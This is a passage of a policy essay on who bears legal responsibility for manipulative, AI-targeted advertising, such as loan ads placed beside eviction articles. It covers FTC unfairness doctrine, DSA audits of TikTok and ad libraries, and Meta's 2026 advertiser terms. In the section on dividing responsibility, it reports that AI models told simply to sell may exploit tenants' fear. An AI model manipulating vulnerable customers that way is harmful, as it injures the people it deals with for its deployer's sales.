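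Unfairness is the better argument against the loan ad. The Commission must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. It does not have to prove intent, so conduct the system learned can qualify. The lender would reply that readers can avoid the injury by ignoring the ad. The Commission partly answered this objection in its 1980 policy statement, where it recognised that sellers may have undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, such as seriously ill people offered fake cures.

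Another federal statute forbids lenders from taking "unreasonable advantage" of a borrower's inability to protect their own interests, which describes the eviction case well. The statute exempts companies that merely sell advertisers time or space. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that platforms that help choose who sees a financial ad, or when, usually do more than that and can be liable. The Bureau withdrew this interpretation in May 2025.

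Congress does not appear to have passed any law specifically on ads in AI assistants. Utah passed one in 2025 for mental health chatbots. Under it, a supplier may not use what a person types to decide whether to show an ad or which product to advertise, unless the ad is for the chatbot itself. The rule has no profiling gap, because it forbids any such use of the conversation. But it covers only chatbots that seem to offer therapy, so it probably doesn't apply to a general assistant like ChatGPT.

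### What two audits found under the Digital Services Act

Solarova and colleagues tested whether TikTok obeys the ban on profiled ads for minors. They set up three pairs of automated accounts, each with one minor and one adult who had the same interests. Over ten days they collected 7,095 videos, and AI models classified 1,346 of them as containing advertising. The researchers then compared each ad's topic with the account's interests.

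Ads bought from TikTok reached the minors less often than the adults and showed no sign of profiling the minors. But the minors' feeds also contained brands' own promotional posts and paid partnerships with influencers, and these did match their interests. The match was five to eight times stronger than for the ads adults received through TikTok's ad system, and strongest for commercial videos that nobody had labelled as advertising.

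TikTok can comply with the ban on profiling and still produce this result, because the Act counts something as an ad only if the platform is paid to promote it. So the ban does not apply when a brand pays an influencer directly. The 2005 directive forbids hidden advertising but does not require platforms to detect it or stop recommending it to children.

Three pairs of accounts are a small sample. The pattern could also arise without TikTok favouring advertising, since a system that matches every video to a user's interests will match the disguised ads too. Solarova and colleagues want lawmakers to widen the definition of an ad and extend the ban on profiling minors to match. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would at least require clear labels on influencer marketing and make brands ensure that the influencers they pay comply.

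The Digital Services Act also requires platforms to tell users why they are seeing an ad, and the largest platforms must publish a searchable library of ads. *A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues) examined 48,511 of these explanations, which a browser extension collected from users of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X in Germany. The explanations on Facebook and Instagram were fairly detailed, while YouTube's were mostly generic. X told some users only that the reason was not available.

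The researchers compared these explanations with the public libraries. Google's library lacked 46.5% of the targeting attributes that users had seen, and X's lacked 28.9%. Only 1.12% of the explanations on YouTube and 0.28% on X referred to context. Context may seldom have mattered, or the platforms may have left it out. A reader who wondered whether the eviction article had prompted the loan ad would probably get no answer.

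The libraries also attributed every targeting choice to the advertiser, even where controlled experiments showed that the platform's software had made it. A regulator who relied on the libraries could blame a lender for the platform's choice.

### Dividing responsibility

The advertiser, the platform, and the developer of any AI model that wrote the ad or talked to the customer may each have contributed to a manipulative ad. It is sensible to divide responsibility by what each knew, what it could control and how much it earned.

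The lender knows what its loans cost and which borrowers fail to repay. It chose to optimise for sales, although it could have set the system to count only loans that borrowers repaid without difficulty. In the earlier illustration, the lender spent $90 on ads beside eviction articles and earned $600 from the loans. It should answer for the loan, for the goal it set, and for keeping the placement once its results gave it reason to investigate.

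The platform knows where the ads ran and which contexts raised the bids, and its software chose the placement. At first the platform earns much less than the lender, since it shares the $90 with the publisher. But other lenders can discover the same pattern, and their competing bids could push the total price from $90 towards $600. Most of the profit would then pass to the platform and the publisher. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026) similarly traces manipulative design to the incentives of businesses that depend on engagement.

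Courts have sometimes refused to treat a platform as a neutral host when it helps to shape or promote users' listings or ads. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace can lose its immunity for users' illegal listings if it helps to optimise or promote them. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the mining billionaire Andrew Forrest pursue a claim against Meta over scam ads that used his image. The ruling, which did not find Meta liable, rested partly on the possibility that Meta's ad tools had contributed to the ads' content.

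A model developer knows how its model behaves in tests and can change that behaviour through training, but may never see a lender's instructions or sales. It usually earns the same fee whether or not the customer borrows. A lender that tells a chatbot to frighten tenants deserves most of the blame, but the developer should share the blame if an ordinary instruction to sell leads the model to exploit tenants' fear, especially since the customer-assistant experiment found that some models hardly did this. The AI Act's bans can apply to both companies, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Commission's guidelines address providers as well as deployers, the companies that use an AI system.

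In the loan example, no company has all the information needed to recognise the harm. The platform knows that the ad ran beside eviction articles, and the lender knows which loans defaulted. A law could require them to share aggregate figures on risky products, which would show whether loans sold in a particular context defaulted unusually often. Shared responsibility also lets each company blame the others. Borrowers would be better protected if they could recover their full losses from any company that broke the law, leaving the companies to divide the cost among themselves.

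### Meta's terms of 30 October 2026

Meta's contract divides the risk very differently. According to Rijo, the trade magazine Adweek reported that new terms, effective from 30 October 2026, make advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever Meta's AI creates or changes in their ads, even through features that Meta turns on itself. Under the earlier wording that Adweek quoted, advertisers were responsible for the AI's output only if they had chosen to use the tools. PPC Land, which Rijo writes for, could not check the new passages or find the earlier wording in Meta's March 2024 terms, so the size of the change is uncertain.

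Other parts of the contract were already one-sided. Meta caps its liability at the greater of $100 or the fees the advertiser paid in the previous 12 months, and advertisers must cover Meta's losses if a third party sues over their ads. Suppose a small lender spends $5,000 a year, and Meta's AI removes the $300 charge from its headline. If claims by borrowers and regulators then cost the lender $50,000, it could recover at most $5,000 from Meta. The contract does not bind borrowers or regulators, so they can still pursue Meta where the law allows, but Meta could try to pass the cost of a borrower's lawsuit back to the lender.

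There is a reasonable case for making advertisers responsible. They know their products and their industry's rules, and Meta cannot tell whether every edited claim about a loan or a medicine is true. An advertiser that can blame the AI has less reason to check its ads. Making a single company responsible also makes it easier for consumers to know whom to sue.

That case depends on the advertiser knowing about the edit and being able to refuse it. Bookshop.org, an online bookseller, found an illustration in one of its Meta ads that nobody at the company had made, because an account update had turned on a generative AI feature. Exverus, an advertising agency, told Adweek that Meta's AI had translated text and generated images, sometimes in campaigns where nobody had enabled the features. Advertisers cannot review changes they don't know about, though they can turn off a feature once they find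 it.

Meta, by contrast, decides when its AI edits an ad, can test the software across millions of campaigns and earns money if the edits bring in more advertising. Meta acknowledges in the reported terms that the features "may make mistakes". If advertisers bear nearly all the cost of those mistakes, Meta has less reason to prevent them, although it could still lose customers. Bookshop.org has turned off all of Meta's AI ad features.

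The earlier rule, as Adweek quoted it, was fairer. An advertiser should answer for edits it requested or approved after seeing them, and Meta should answer for edits it applied on its own. The same principle could apply to placements, now that Meta has removed many of advertisers' controls. A lender that cannot exclude a placement should not bear sole responsibility for what Meta's system learns to do there.
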